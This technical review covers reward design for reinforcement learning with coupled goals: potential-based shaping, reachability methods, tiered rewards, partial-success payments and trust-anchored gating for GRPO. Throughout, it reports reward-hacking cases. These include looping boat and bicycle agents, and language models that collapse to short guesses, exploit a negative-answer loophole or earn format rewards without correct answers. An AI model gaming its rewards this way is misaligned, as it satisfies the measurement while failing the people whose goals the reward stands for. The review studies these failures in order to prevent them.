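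The guarantee requires that rewards not be random and that utility be smooth, meaning that a tiny change in the totals can't cause a large change in utility. A strict pass mark isn't smooth, so rounding could turn a narrow pass into a fail. The parcel example avoids this problem because its totals are always exactly 0 or 1 and need no rounding. The algorithm also needs the probabilities of moving between states, but Peng and colleagues describe a second algorithm that learns them by exploring.

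They tested the algorithm on two simulated grid worlds with several utility functions, and it beat all four alternatives in 19 of 22 comparisons. In a taxi task with five groups of passengers, it scored 2.31 on the geometric mean, compared with 1.18 for the best alternative and 0 for a weighted sum. But with two groups and the minimum as the utility, it scored 3.00, while a method that served each group in turn for a fixed time scored 4.07. The spacing in the experiments was wider than the guarantee allows, so the guarantee doesn't rule out such losses. Movements and rewards in the grid worlds were also deterministic, so the results show the benefit of remembering past rewards but not how well the algorithm handles gambles like Covered route.

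### Rewards after deployment

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out that an agent with an augmented state, unlike an ordinary agent, still needs rewards after it has finished learning, because it can't update its running totals without them. Earlier work had overlooked this.

In their example, the agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and then chooses between those same two rewards. The utility is the smaller of the two goals' totals. An agent that knows what it received can choose the other reward and always finish with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. An agent that doesn't know has to guess, so it finishes with (4, 4) half the time and with (8, 0) or (0, 8) otherwise, for an average utility of 2.

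Rewards are still available after training in a video game, but they may not be for a robot. Developers sometimes measure a robot's rewards in the laboratory with thermal cameras or motion-capture systems that the finished robot won't have. Memory flags can cause the same problem, since something has to detect when the robot meets a goal.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions after deployment. This works less well if the rewards involve chance. In the example, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), every time, so the agent would still have to guess. If the agent could choose a safe path at the start that always gave (3, 3), it should take that path, for a utility of 3. An agent trained with the true rewards wouldn't learn to do this, because the risky path is worth 4 when the agent can see what it received. Designers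 who know that the true rewards won't be available after deployment should therefore use predicted rewards throughout training.

The agent doesn't need the running totals if it receives rewards only at the end of the episode, as with the single dry parcel, because it has no earlier rewards to remember. It also doesn't need them if they are the same every time it reaches a given state.

### Reaching two targets

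Sharpless and colleagues avoid running totals by scoring an episode on its best or worst moments. Their method comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that calculates whether a system can reach a target or stay out of danger. In the reach-reach problem, the agent has to visit two targets in either order. Each target has a score that is positive inside it and negative outside, and the value of a state $s$ is

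$$V_{RR}(s) = \max_{\text{actions}}\; \min\Big\{\max_t r_1(s_t),\; \max_t r_2(s_t)\Big\}$$

The agent's overall score is the smaller of its best scores on the two targets. Those best scores can come at different times, such as step 3 and step 10. Staying at one target earns nothing extra, whereas with a sum of rewards the agent could keep collecting reward there.

Calculating how well the agent can reach each target separately and taking the smaller value doesn't show whether it can reach both. Sharpless and colleagues give the example of a boat that has to take supplies to two islands, side by side in a fast river. The boat starts upstream and can reach either island, so both separate values are positive. But the current is too strong for it to cross from one island to the other, so it can't reach both.

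Their solution is to give credit for reaching one target only if the agent can still reach the other from there. If $V_1(s)$ and $V_2(s)$ are the best scores the agent can achieve on each target separately, starting from $s$, the new reward is

$$\tilde r(s) = \max\Big\{\min\{r_1(s),\, V_2(s)\},\; \min\{r_2(s),\, V_1(s)\}\Big\}$$

Suppose scores are 1 inside a target and −1 outside. When the boat is at the western island, $r_1$ is 1 but $V_2$ is −1, so the new reward $\tilde r$ is −1. If a stronger engine let the boat cross, $V_2$ and $\tilde r$ would both be 1. Sharpless and colleagues prove that getting the highest possible value of $\tilde r$ at any one moment is equivalent to the original problem. An agent can therefore solve three problems with one target each instead of one problem with two targets. The policy also needs to remember its best score so far on each target, and they prove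 that no further memory would help.

### Reaching a target and staying safe

In the reach-always-avoid problem, the agent has to reach a target and never enter a hazard, even afterwards. If $q$ is positive outside the hazard and negative inside it, the value is

$$V_{RAA}(s) = \max_{\text{actions}}\; \min\Big\{\max_t r(s_t),\; \min_t q(s_t)\Big\}$$

An older formulation required the agent to avoid the hazard only until it reached the target. That is enough for delivering the parcel if rain after delivery doesn't matter, but not for a jet that has to fly through a section of airspace with a wall just beyond it. The solution is again to change the reward for arriving, this time to $\min\{r(s), V_A(s)\}$, where $V_A(s)$ measures how well the agent can avoid the hazard forever, starting from $s$. The jet then earns a positive reward for flying through the right airspace only if it can still avoid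 the wall.

Sharpless and colleagues built these rewards into a version of PPO called DOHJ-PPO. It uses extra neural networks to learn the separate values and the combined value at the same time. It also trains on the separate problems from states that the combined policy visits, because an agent trained only to avoid hazards might learn to avoid them in states far from the target. Without this step, the method did no better than standard alternatives.

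They compared it with ten other methods on both problems in four simulated environments, including a fighter jet and a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah. Across 1,000 test episodes, it had the highest or second-highest rate of joint success on every task. Most of the other methods often met one goal, but few regularly met both on the harder tasks.

The comparison also shows that an agent can learn poorly even when its reward is close to the true goal. Sharpless and colleagues tried three versions of a constrained form of PPO on the reach-reach tasks. The version that used the smaller of the two best scores so far as its reward did much worse than the other two. The version that added those scores did much better, even though a sum can reward partial success. They suggest that the abrupt changes caused by taking minimums and maximums may have made learning harder.

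The proofs assume that each action has a predictable result. When results depend on chance, the smaller of two averages can differ from the average of the smaller score, as it does for the coin toss between Wait and Open road. DOHJ-PPO handles chance only approximately.

The method still did well when Sharpless and colleagues added random noise to HalfCheetah's movements. On the reach-reach task, its best result beat the next-best method's by more than 30%, except at one noise level, where it led by more than 15%. On the reach-always-avoid task, it led by 8% to 22% until the noise became severe, when every method did equally badly. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) extends the proofs to problems with an adversary and applies them to drug dosing. Planning against an adversary protects against the worst case, which isn't the same as maximising the chance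 of joint success. For example, every route might fail in the worst case, but the parcel's owner would still prefer the route that works 40% of the time.

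## Adding guidance rewards without changing the best policy

When the robot rarely achieves its goals together, a coupled reward gives it little to learn from. The designer can train it in stages or add a shaping reward for progress, but a robot trained with shaping may collect that reward without ever finishing the task.

### Three classic failures

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) used shaping to help an agent learn more quickly how to ride a bicycle to a goal. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) recounts that one version of the agent learned to ride in circles because it earned more by collecting the shaping reward than by reaching the goal. In another often-told case, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stay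 beside it and touch it repeatedly.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Its agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

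### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the shaping reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of its ordinary reward. Moving to a better state usually earns something, and moving back costs it again. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

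$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because the sum telescopes. The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels.

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does. The final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on where the agent ends up, so the designer has to set it to 0. Shaping then lowers the return of every episode by $\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns stay the same. Even a misleading potential can't change which policy is best, though it can slow learning.

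Suppose the covered route runs from the depot through an arcade and then an underpass to the address. The potentials are 0.2 in the depot, 0.5 in the arcade, 0.8 in the underpass and 0 once the episode ends. Without discounting, the shaping rewards along this route are +0.3, +0.3 and −0.8, which add up to −0.2. If the parcel arrives dry, the last step also brings the reward of 1, for a total of 0.8. If the robot waits in the depot, it gets no shaping reward until the episode ends, when it gets −0.2.

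The average scores therefore fall from 0.40 to 0.20 for Covered route, from 0.10 to −0.10 for Open road, and from 0 to −0.20 for Wait. Covered route still leads by the same margins, but the robot now earns rewards on its first two steps.

### Getting the details right

The final potential is easy to get wrong because a designer who scores states by their distance from the address would naturally give the address the highest potential. Suppose the address keeps a potential of 1 when the trip ends there, and failed trips end back at the depot. Every delivery, wet or dry, then earns 0.8 in shaping rewards. Open road scores 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.86 and Covered route only 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the shaping once again rewards delivering wet parcels.

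*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a starker example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent prefers the first whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting only the last shaping reward to 0 doesn't help, since differences in potential one step earlier can cause the same problem. The potential must be 0 wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, but a state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

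The formula must also use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the guidance reward is the plain increase in potential, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the robot gains 0.3 for going to the arcade and loses only 0.27, after discounting, for coming back. It therefore gains 0.03 on each round trip. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which trains real robots using a model's estimate of their progress as the potential, considers the plain increase but uses the discounted form to keep the best policy the same.

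Many algorithms keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return that will follow. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose Q-values start at the potentials. The potentials therefore act as initial estimates of the return, which the agent corrects through experience.

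Potentials may also change during training, which lets *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keep improving a potential that comes from a model trained on images and text. Attempts to extend the guarantee to every kind of shaping reward have been less successful. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any reward into a potential-based one, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy. They proposed shrinking the shaping reward to zero by the end of training.

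Potential-based shaping gives no guidance to a language model whose whole response counts as one action. The episode goes straight from the prompt to the end, so every response to a given prompt gets the same shaping reward, which is the negative of the prompt's potential. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group mean. To guide the model, a designer would have to treat the response as a series of steps and assign potentials to unfinished responses.

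### Shaping a reward vector

With several objectives, each reward can have its own potential. Mannion and colleagues prove that this leaves the Pareto front unchanged. Shaping lowers every policy's expected return on an objective by the same amount, so a policy that dominated another still does. The proof also holds if the designer combines the rewards first and shapes the result.

Mannion and colleagues tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a simulated task in which a submarine looks for treasure. There are ten treasures, and the more distant ones are more valuable. One reward is −1 per step and the other is the value of the treasure, so each treasure corresponds to one Pareto-optimal policy. They trained agents on weighted sums of the two rewards, using 100 different sets of weights. In the original task, where most of the policies lie in a dent in the Pareto front, the agents found only the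 nearest and farthest treasures. In a version without the dent, they found all ten.

Agents learned the same final policies whether they had no shaping, a helpful potential or a misleading one that drew the submarine towards an empty corner. The helpful potential made learning faster and the misleading one made it slower. Early in training, agents with the helpful potential tried some of the policies in the dent, but later abandoned them because the weighted sum still favoured the extremes, and shaping can't correct a poorly chosen reward.

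van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, warn that shaping objectives separately can distort the Pareto front. This doesn't contradict the proof, because their warning is about shaping methods in general, such as rewards for curiosity, and the proof covers only potential-based shaping. Their own method deals with objectives that pay at different rates, where the agent tends to neglect one that pays only at the end of an episode. A neural network learns to spread that final payment over the steps, using the more frequent rewards as clues, so that the step rewards add up to roughly the original total.

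On simulated robots, this more than doubled the hypervolume, a measure of how much of the range of possible outcomes a set of policies dominates. It even beat agents that received the true reward at every step, by up to 32%. The method also trains the robots to respond to mirror-image situations with mirror-image movements, which could explain some of the gain.

### Couple first, then shape

When the goals are coupled, shaping must preserve both the Pareto front and the policy on it with the highest utility. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that shaping may change the best policy when a non-linear utility function is applied to the shaped rewards, so it matters whether shaping comes before or after the utility function.

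If the designer multiplies the parcel's two rewards and then adds a shaping reward, the agent's reward is $r_1 r_2 + F$. The proof applies as before, since $r_1 r_2$ is an ordinary single reward, as long as the state contains everything it depends on. If the designer shapes each reward and then multiplies, the result is

$$(r_1 + F_1)(r_2 + F_2) = r_1 r_2 + r_1 F_2 + r_2 F_1 + F_1 F_2$$

The last three terms don't cancel over an episode. The worst is $F_1 F_2$, because when the robot retreats, both shaping rewards are negative, so their product is positive.

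The table uses the potentials from the covered route for both rewards, without discounting.

| What happens | Couple, then shape | Shape, then multiply at each step |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel arrives dry | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.22 |
| The parcel gets soaked on the last step and never arrives | 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.82 |
| The robot goes to the arcade and back | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |

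Shaping before multiplying gives a ruined parcel almost four times the reward of a dry delivery. The robot can also earn 0.18 for every trip to the arcade and back, so it would do best to repeat that trip until the episode ends, much like the bicycle.

Multiplying the totals for the episode is safer but can still go wrong. If both potentials start at $-c$ and end at 0, shaping raises each total by $c$, and the product becomes

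$$(G_1 + c)(G_2 + c) = G_1 G_2 + c\,(G_1 + G_2) + c^2$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the original totals. The middle term is a weighted sum, and it grows with $c$. Suppose each potential is minus the distance to the address in kilometres and the depot is 2 km away, so $c = 2$. Covered route then averages 0.40 + 2 × 0.80 + 4 = 6.0, while Open road averages 0.10 + 2 × 1.05 + 4 = 6.2 and wins. It does so whenever $c$ is above 1.2. Adding 2 to every potential except the final one makes the potential 0 at the start as well, so the totals and their product return to their original values.

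The potential can be any function of the state, so a designer can use it to make the guidance reflect the coupling between goals. For the parcel, the potential could be the fraction of the trip completed if the parcel is dry and 0 if it is wet, so that progress with a wet parcel earns no guidance reward. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) develops a general version for robots with safety, target and comfort requirements.

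*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses this approach for target and comfort requirements and handles safety with separate constraints. The potential is the sum of the requirements' scores, each weighted by the product of the scores of all the more important requirements. A comfortable ride therefore adds little to the potential if the car is far from its target. Berducci and colleagues report that their method learned faster and produced more comfortable behaviour than other recent approaches, and that its policies transferred smoothly from simulation to small self-driving race cars.

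### Several agents

The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn together. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the set of Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. But there may be several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. A bad potential can therefore lead to a worse final result as well as slow learning.

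Mannion, Devlin and colleagues tested this in *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) with 50 simulated tourists choosing among five sections of a beach. The objectives are to keep each section close to its capacity of three people and to give it an even mix of two types of tourist. With so many tourists, the best solutions crowd most of them into one section and leave the others pleasant. Mannion and colleagues combined the objectives with equal weights, then added the shaping reward.

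Over 50 training runs, agents with the shared reward alone found none of the 12 Pareto-optimal combinations of results. Agents with a potential that favoured the middle section found ten, and those with a potential that spread everyone evenly found one. In a harder version with 100 tourists and 19 Pareto-optimal results, none of the three groups found any. The average hypervolume, out of a possible 3.35, was 2.85 with the middle potential, 2.16 without shaping and 1.97 with the even-spread potential, so the even-spread potential did worse than no shaping.

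Difference rewards, another kind of shaping, did best in both versions. Each agent's reward is the group's score minus the score the group would have had without that agent, so it measures the agent's own contribution. Agents with this reward found all 12 Pareto-optimal results in the easier version and 16 of the 19 in the harder one.

### Several shaping rewards at once

A designer may have several ideas about what progress looks like and not know which is best. *Combining Multiple Correlated Reward and Shaping Signals by Measuring Confidence* (Brys, Nowé and colleagues, 2014) suggests copying the reward several times and adding a different potential-based shaping reward to each copy. The copies act as separate objectives, but there is no trade-off between them because they all have the same best policy. This would suit the parcel example if every copy started from the coupled reward for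 a dry delivery. Separate rewards for delivery and dryness couldn't serve as the copies, since their best policies differ.

The agent learns Q-values for every copy. Before each action, it finds the copy whose Q-values differ most clearly between the available actions and follows that copy.

Brys and colleagues tried this on a task where two predators chase one prey around a grid. The three potentials rewarded a predator for being close to the prey, for being on the opposite side of it from the other predator, and for keeping away from the other predator. At the end of training, the predators needed 117 steps to catch the prey without shaping. With the potentials rescaled to similar ranges, they needed 90 steps with closeness alone, 94 with the sum of all three and 88 with the new method. The predators mostly followed the closeness potential when the prey was far away and the opposite-side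 potential when it was near.

Without the rescaling, agents took 452 steps to catch the prey with closeness alone and 1,257 with separation alone, but still 88 with the new method. All of these shaping rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but an agent may still be very far from that policy when training stops. After 1,000 episodes, some of the agents trained with shaping were several times worse than agents trained without it.

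### Tiered Reward

The designer could instead build the guidance into the main reward. Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues, in *Tiered Reward* (2024), sort states into tiers from worst to best and give every state in a tier the same reward. With three tiers (obstacles, ordinary states and goals), the rewards must satisfy

$$r_{\text{obstacle}} < \frac{r_{\text{ordinary}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}$$

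where reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the task. The middle term is the return from wandering among ordinary states forever, so the goal has to be worth more than that and an obstacle less.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a reward is always Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it. One policy dominates another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and it is strictly better on at least one of these at some point. Ranking the tiers correctly is not enough to ensure this. In a small grid world with lava, Zhou and colleagues tried 1,000 random rewards that ranked lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal, and 90.5% led to a dominated policy.

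The guarantee doesn't determine how much risk to accept. Suppose a dry delivery is the goal, a soaked parcel is an obstacle and $\gamma$ is 0.9. With rewards of 0 for the goal and −1 for ordinary states, waiting forever returns −10. If the obstacle reward is −11, Covered route averages 0.6 × (−11) = −6.6, so it is better than waiting. If the obstacle reward is −20, the average is −12 and the robot should stay in the depot. Both averages ignore travel time, which doesn't change either comparison. Both rewards satisfy the condition and both policies are Pareto-optimal, but the owner wants only one of the policies.

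With more tiers, every reward is zero or negative, and each tier's reward must be less than the reward of the tier above it divided by $1-\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, six tiers could have rewards of 0, −0.1, −1.1, −11.1, −111.1 and −1,111.1, from highest to lowest. These rewards encourage the agent to reach higher tiers quickly and strongly discourage it from falling back.

Zhou and colleagues compared Tiered Reward with a penalty of 1 per step and with potential-based shaping that used the tier rewards as potentials. In a grid where the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, Tiered Reward learned fastest, and the shaping was orders of magnitude slower than even the penalty. Wiewiora's result suggests that this is because potentials as low as −1,111 are equivalent to extremely pessimistic initial Q-values. Whatever the agent tries first then looks better than anything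 it hasn't tried, so it stops exploring. The shaping did better when Zhou and colleagues started the agent with very high Q-values, though Tiered Reward still learned faster. They don't conclude that shaping is ineffective, and a potential on a more modest scale would have been a fairer comparison.

Tiered Reward also performed better on three navigation tasks in which the agent learned from images with PPO, although on one of them learning was faster at first with the shaping. More tiers usually helped, but in a task with four rooms, performance fell with more than five. Zhou and colleagues rescaled the rewards to between −1 and 0, which put the upper tiers so close to 0 that the agent could barely distinguish them.

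Direct follow-ups are hard to find. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) also uses the term "tiered reward", but for a different design, applied to the care of patients with chronic diseases. The agent gets a positive reward when a patient reaches each of three milestones, which provides roughly five to ten times as many rewards per year as rewarding only the last. The agent still gets a reward if a patient reaches only the first milestone, so the size of that reward would matter if the milestones were coupled goals.

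## Rewards for reaching only part of the goal

When goals are coupled, a reward for reaching a milestone can make it best for the agent to stop there. The reward size at which this happens depends on how often each available policy meets one goal and how often it meets both.

### The threshold for partial payment

Suppose the parcel's owner gives the robot a reward of 1 for meeting both goals, $c$ for meeting exactly one, and 0 for meeting neither. Wait always meets exactly one goal, so its expected reward is $c$. Open road meets both on 10% of trips and exactly one on 85%, so its expected reward is $0.10 + 0.85c$. Covered route meets both on 40% of trips and neither on the rest, so its expected reward is 0.40 for any $c$.

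| Partial payment $c$ | Wait | Open road | Covered route | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Covered route |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 | Covered route |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.40 | Open road |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.40 | Wait |

Covered route beats Open road while $0.40 > 0.10 + 0.85c$, so $c$ must be below 0.30/0.85, or about 0.353. It beats Wait while $c$ is below 0.40, so it is the best policy only while $c$ is below about 0.353. A partial reward of 0.5 gives half the sum of the two original rewards, so it ranks the policies in the same order as the sum does.

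In general, let $J$ be the probability that a policy meets both goals and $S$ the probability that it meets exactly one. Its expected reward is $J + cS$, so policy A beats policy B when

$$J_A - J_B > c\,(S_B - S_A)$$

If A has the higher joint success rate $J$ and B has the higher partial success rate $S$, the reward for partial success must be below $(J_A - J_B)/(S_B - S_A)$ to keep A ahead. If A has the higher joint success rate and at least as high a partial success rate, no positive reward for partial success can put B ahead.

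The limit is lower while the robot is still learning. Suppose it has half mastered the covered route, delivering a dry parcel on 20% of trips and failing at both goals on the rest. The limit is then (0.20 − 0.10)/0.85, or about 0.118. A partial reward of 0.3 would be safe for the fully trained robot, but the robot in training would earn 0.355 on average for taking Open road and only 0.20 for practising the covered route.

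GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three of eight responses receive a partial reward $c$ and the other five receive nothing, each of the three gets an advantage of about +1.29, whether $c$ is 0.5 or 0.001. Shrinking the partial reward therefore reduces its influence only in groups where another response reaches the full goal.

### Counting outcomes in four cells

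To check for this failure, a designer can run the policy on a few hundred episodes and count how many meet both goals, only the first, only the second, and neither. The designer can compute $J$ and $S$ for the inequality from these counts, but not from average rewards. Repeating the count during training shows whether a rising reward comes from joint success or from one goal alone. Rare outcomes need large samples. If joint success happens in 1% of episodes, a sample of 100 will contain none about 37% of the time.

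Format rewards are a simple example. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, says that developers often ask online whether a format reward of 1 with accuracy still at 0 is a bug. It isn't, because a model that can't yet solve the problems can still put a number in the answer box and earn the format reward alone. In an audit, every response would fall in the "format only" cell. Verma recommends multiplying the format reward by correctness instead of adding it, so that a well-formatted wrong answer earns no more than a badly formatted one.

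The total reward can hide the problem. Verma also trained a search agent on a sum of five rewards, and its training score stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run later collapsed into overlong responses. Doubling the maximum length didn't help, and Verma concluded that the reward's structure was at fault.

### Why the easier goal can take over

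Li and colleagues analyse the problem with a small model that has a primary goal, such as a correct answer, and an auxiliary one, such as a short response. At a single prompt, a policy chooses among three actions. One achieves nothing, and the other two amount to guessing and solving:

| Outcome | Guess | Solve |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | $\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Short only | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Correct only | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ |
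| Neither | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

Here $\eta$ is the probability that an attempt to solve the problem meets both goals, and $\rho$ is the probability that an attempt is correct when it doesn't meet both.

A combining rule is symmetric if swapping the two rewards leaves the result unchanged. If a symmetric rule pays 0 for neither goal and $c$ for exactly one, the expected reward for guessing exceeds that for solving by

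$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,c$$

The difference arises because guessing always earns at least $c$, while trying to solve the problem sometimes earns nothing. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $c = 0.5$, guessing earns 0.55 on average and trying to solve the problem earns 0.505.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges to guessing, whatever the starting policy, as long as $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1. The reward must be higher for reaching one goal than for reaching none, and at least as high for reaching both as for reaching one. The proof pairs the possible outcomes of guessing and solving so that guessing never gets a lower reward than solving. Since a higher reward never lowers a response's advantage, guessing has the higher average advantage. The probability of the action that achieves nothing falls toward zero, and guessing then replaces solving.

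In the worked calculation, the policy starts by solving 45% of the time and guessing 5% of the time. Solving becomes more common at first, but guessing later overtakes it and reaches 99% after 10,235 updates. If the user's true utility weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the final policy has a utility of 0.19, compared with 0.83 for always solving.

The theorem leaves out random variation between groups and keeps $\rho$ fixed, whereas real training may make the model better at solving problems. Convergence can also be extremely slow, taking a million updates in one case with $\eta = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$.

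Giving the auxiliary reward a smaller weight breaks the symmetry, but it isn't a reliable fix with GRPO. When the goals are incompatible ($\eta = 0$), an ordinary policy gradient favours solving as long as the auxiliary weight is less than $\rho$ times the primary one. In GRPO training with groups of eight, $\rho = 0.3$ and a starting policy that mostly guessed, training still favoured guessing even when its weight was a thousandth of the primary weight. Many groups contained no correct response, and in those groups dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the small weight.

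### A product and a one-sided gate

The theorem doesn't apply to a product, because a product gives no reward for meeting only one goal. But guessing and solving both achieve joint success with probability $\eta$, so under a product they have the same reward distribution, and GRPO can't distinguish them by their rewards. Li and colleagues prove that in this situation, whichever action starts out more probable comes to dominate. If $\eta$ is 0, neither action is ever rewarded and the policy doesn't change.

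Whether this indifference is a fault depends on what the user wants. The parcel's owner values only joint success, so they would be equally indifferent. But someone who wants correct answers, preferably short ones, would much rather have a long correct answer than a short wrong one.

For users like this, Li and colleagues propose trust-anchored gating, or TAG. One reward is the anchor, and the other counts only if the agent earns the anchor:

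$$r = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

$R_P$ is the primary reward, $R_A$ is the auxiliary reward, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\lambda = 1$, a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0. The table again uses $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$.

| Rule | Pay for short only | Pay for correct only | Expected reward for guessing | Expected reward for solving |
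|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| TAG, $\lambda = 1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.505 |

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO with TAG converges to solving from any starting policy and for any positive $\lambda$, if $\rho$ is above 0 and $\eta$ is below 1.

TAG still rewards one kind of partial success, so it can fail when neither goal has value alone. If delivery were the anchor in the parcel example and $\lambda$ were 1, a wet delivery would receive 0.5, and Open road would beat Covered route by 0.525 to 0.40. The owner would need to set $\lambda$ above about 1.83 to bring the reward for a wet delivery below the 0.353 threshold. If dryness were the anchor and $\lambda$ were still 1, Wait would receive 0.5 and win. The owner would need to set $\lambda$ above 1.5 to prevent this.

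### Tests of trust-anchored gating

Li and colleagues trained language models on hard mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response under 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the probability that at least one of four attempts is correct. For Qwen3-4B, pass@4 was 0.634 after training on correctness alone, 0.220 after training on the sum of the two rewards, and 0.581 with TAG. Responses averaged 310 tokens with correctness alone and 175 with TAG. The model trained on the sum averaged 9 tokens, enough for an answer but no working.

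Their published rates for single attempts imply the following four-cell counts:

| Training reward | Correct and short | Correct only | Short only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 11.8% | 38.5% | 8.1% | 41.6% |
| Sum | 20.7% | 0% | 79.3% | 0% |
| TAG | 33.2% | 10.6% | 37.3% | 18.9% |

The summed reward produced more joint successes than rewarding correctness alone, because a bare guess is sometimes right. A designer who looked only at joint successes would think the summed reward had helped.

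The counts also show why the sum didn't lead to the better policy. By the inequality, the TAG model gets a higher average reward than the guesser only if the reward for reaching exactly one goal is below about 0.40. Half the sum gives 0.5 for one goal, so the guesser averages 0.60 and the TAG model 0.57. TAG doesn't fully solve the problem either, since 37.3% of the TAG model's responses were short and wrong, compared with 8.1% after training on correctness alone.

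Rewarding only joint success did no better than summing the two rewards here. A model trained on the smaller of the two rewards also ended up with 9-token guesses and a pass@4 of 0.219, even though short wrong answers received no reward. The untrained model gave short correct answers only 0.3% of the time, so guessing correctly about 20% of the time was a large improvement. The model apparently settled on guessing and never found a policy like TAG's, which achieved joint success 33.2% of the time. TAG gave half the reward for long correct answers, so its model was still rewarded for solving problems while it learned to shorten its answers.

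In another test, the auxiliary reward was a deliberate loophole that rewarded any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. After training on the sum, Qwen3-4B gave negative answers almost every time and its pass@4 was 0.041. With TAG it was 0.632. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented the collapse in Qwen3-4B but not in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and they didn't prevent it in either model when the auxiliary reward was for brevity.

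TAG also worked on a programming task with a reward for fast code. Qwen3-4B trained with TAG had a pass@4 of 0.595, about the same as when it was trained for correctness alone, and its programs ran in 434 milliseconds on average instead of 486. When the correctness and speed rewards were simply summed, pass@4 fell to 0.350, below the untrained model's 0.459.

The advantage was much smaller in one of the tests on Llama models. With a limit of 128 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B learned to reason within the limit when it trained on the sum, and it got between 55% and 62% of answers right. It got 62.7% right with TAG and 76.6% when it trained on correctness alone. Short answers therefore aren't always guesses, and training with a one-sided gate can still make answers shorter but less accurate.

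### Choosing the anchor

A designer who knows which goal matters most can make it the anchor. Otherwise, Li and colleagues propose training a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and choosing the reward that changes the model least. They measure the change by how improbable the trained copy's responses are under the original model, per token. They expect a reward with an easy loophole to push the model into strange behaviour, such as answering every question with the same negative number.

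This method chose correctness in all of Li and colleagues' settings. The copies trained on the auxiliary reward changed 2.8 to 23 times as much as those trained on correctness. When they reversed the comparison and measured how improbable the original model's responses were under the trained copy, training for brevity appeared to change Qwen3-4B less than training for correctness, because the original model almost never produces the brevity-trained copy's strange new responses.

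The method could fail if the model already uses the loophole often. In the three-action model, the change equals $-\log$ of the starting probability of the action that training ends up with. If the model initially guesses half the time and solves the problem 5% of the time, the change is about 0.7 for guessing and 3.0 for solving. Brevity would then become the anchor, and the gate would reward short wrong answers but not long correct ones.

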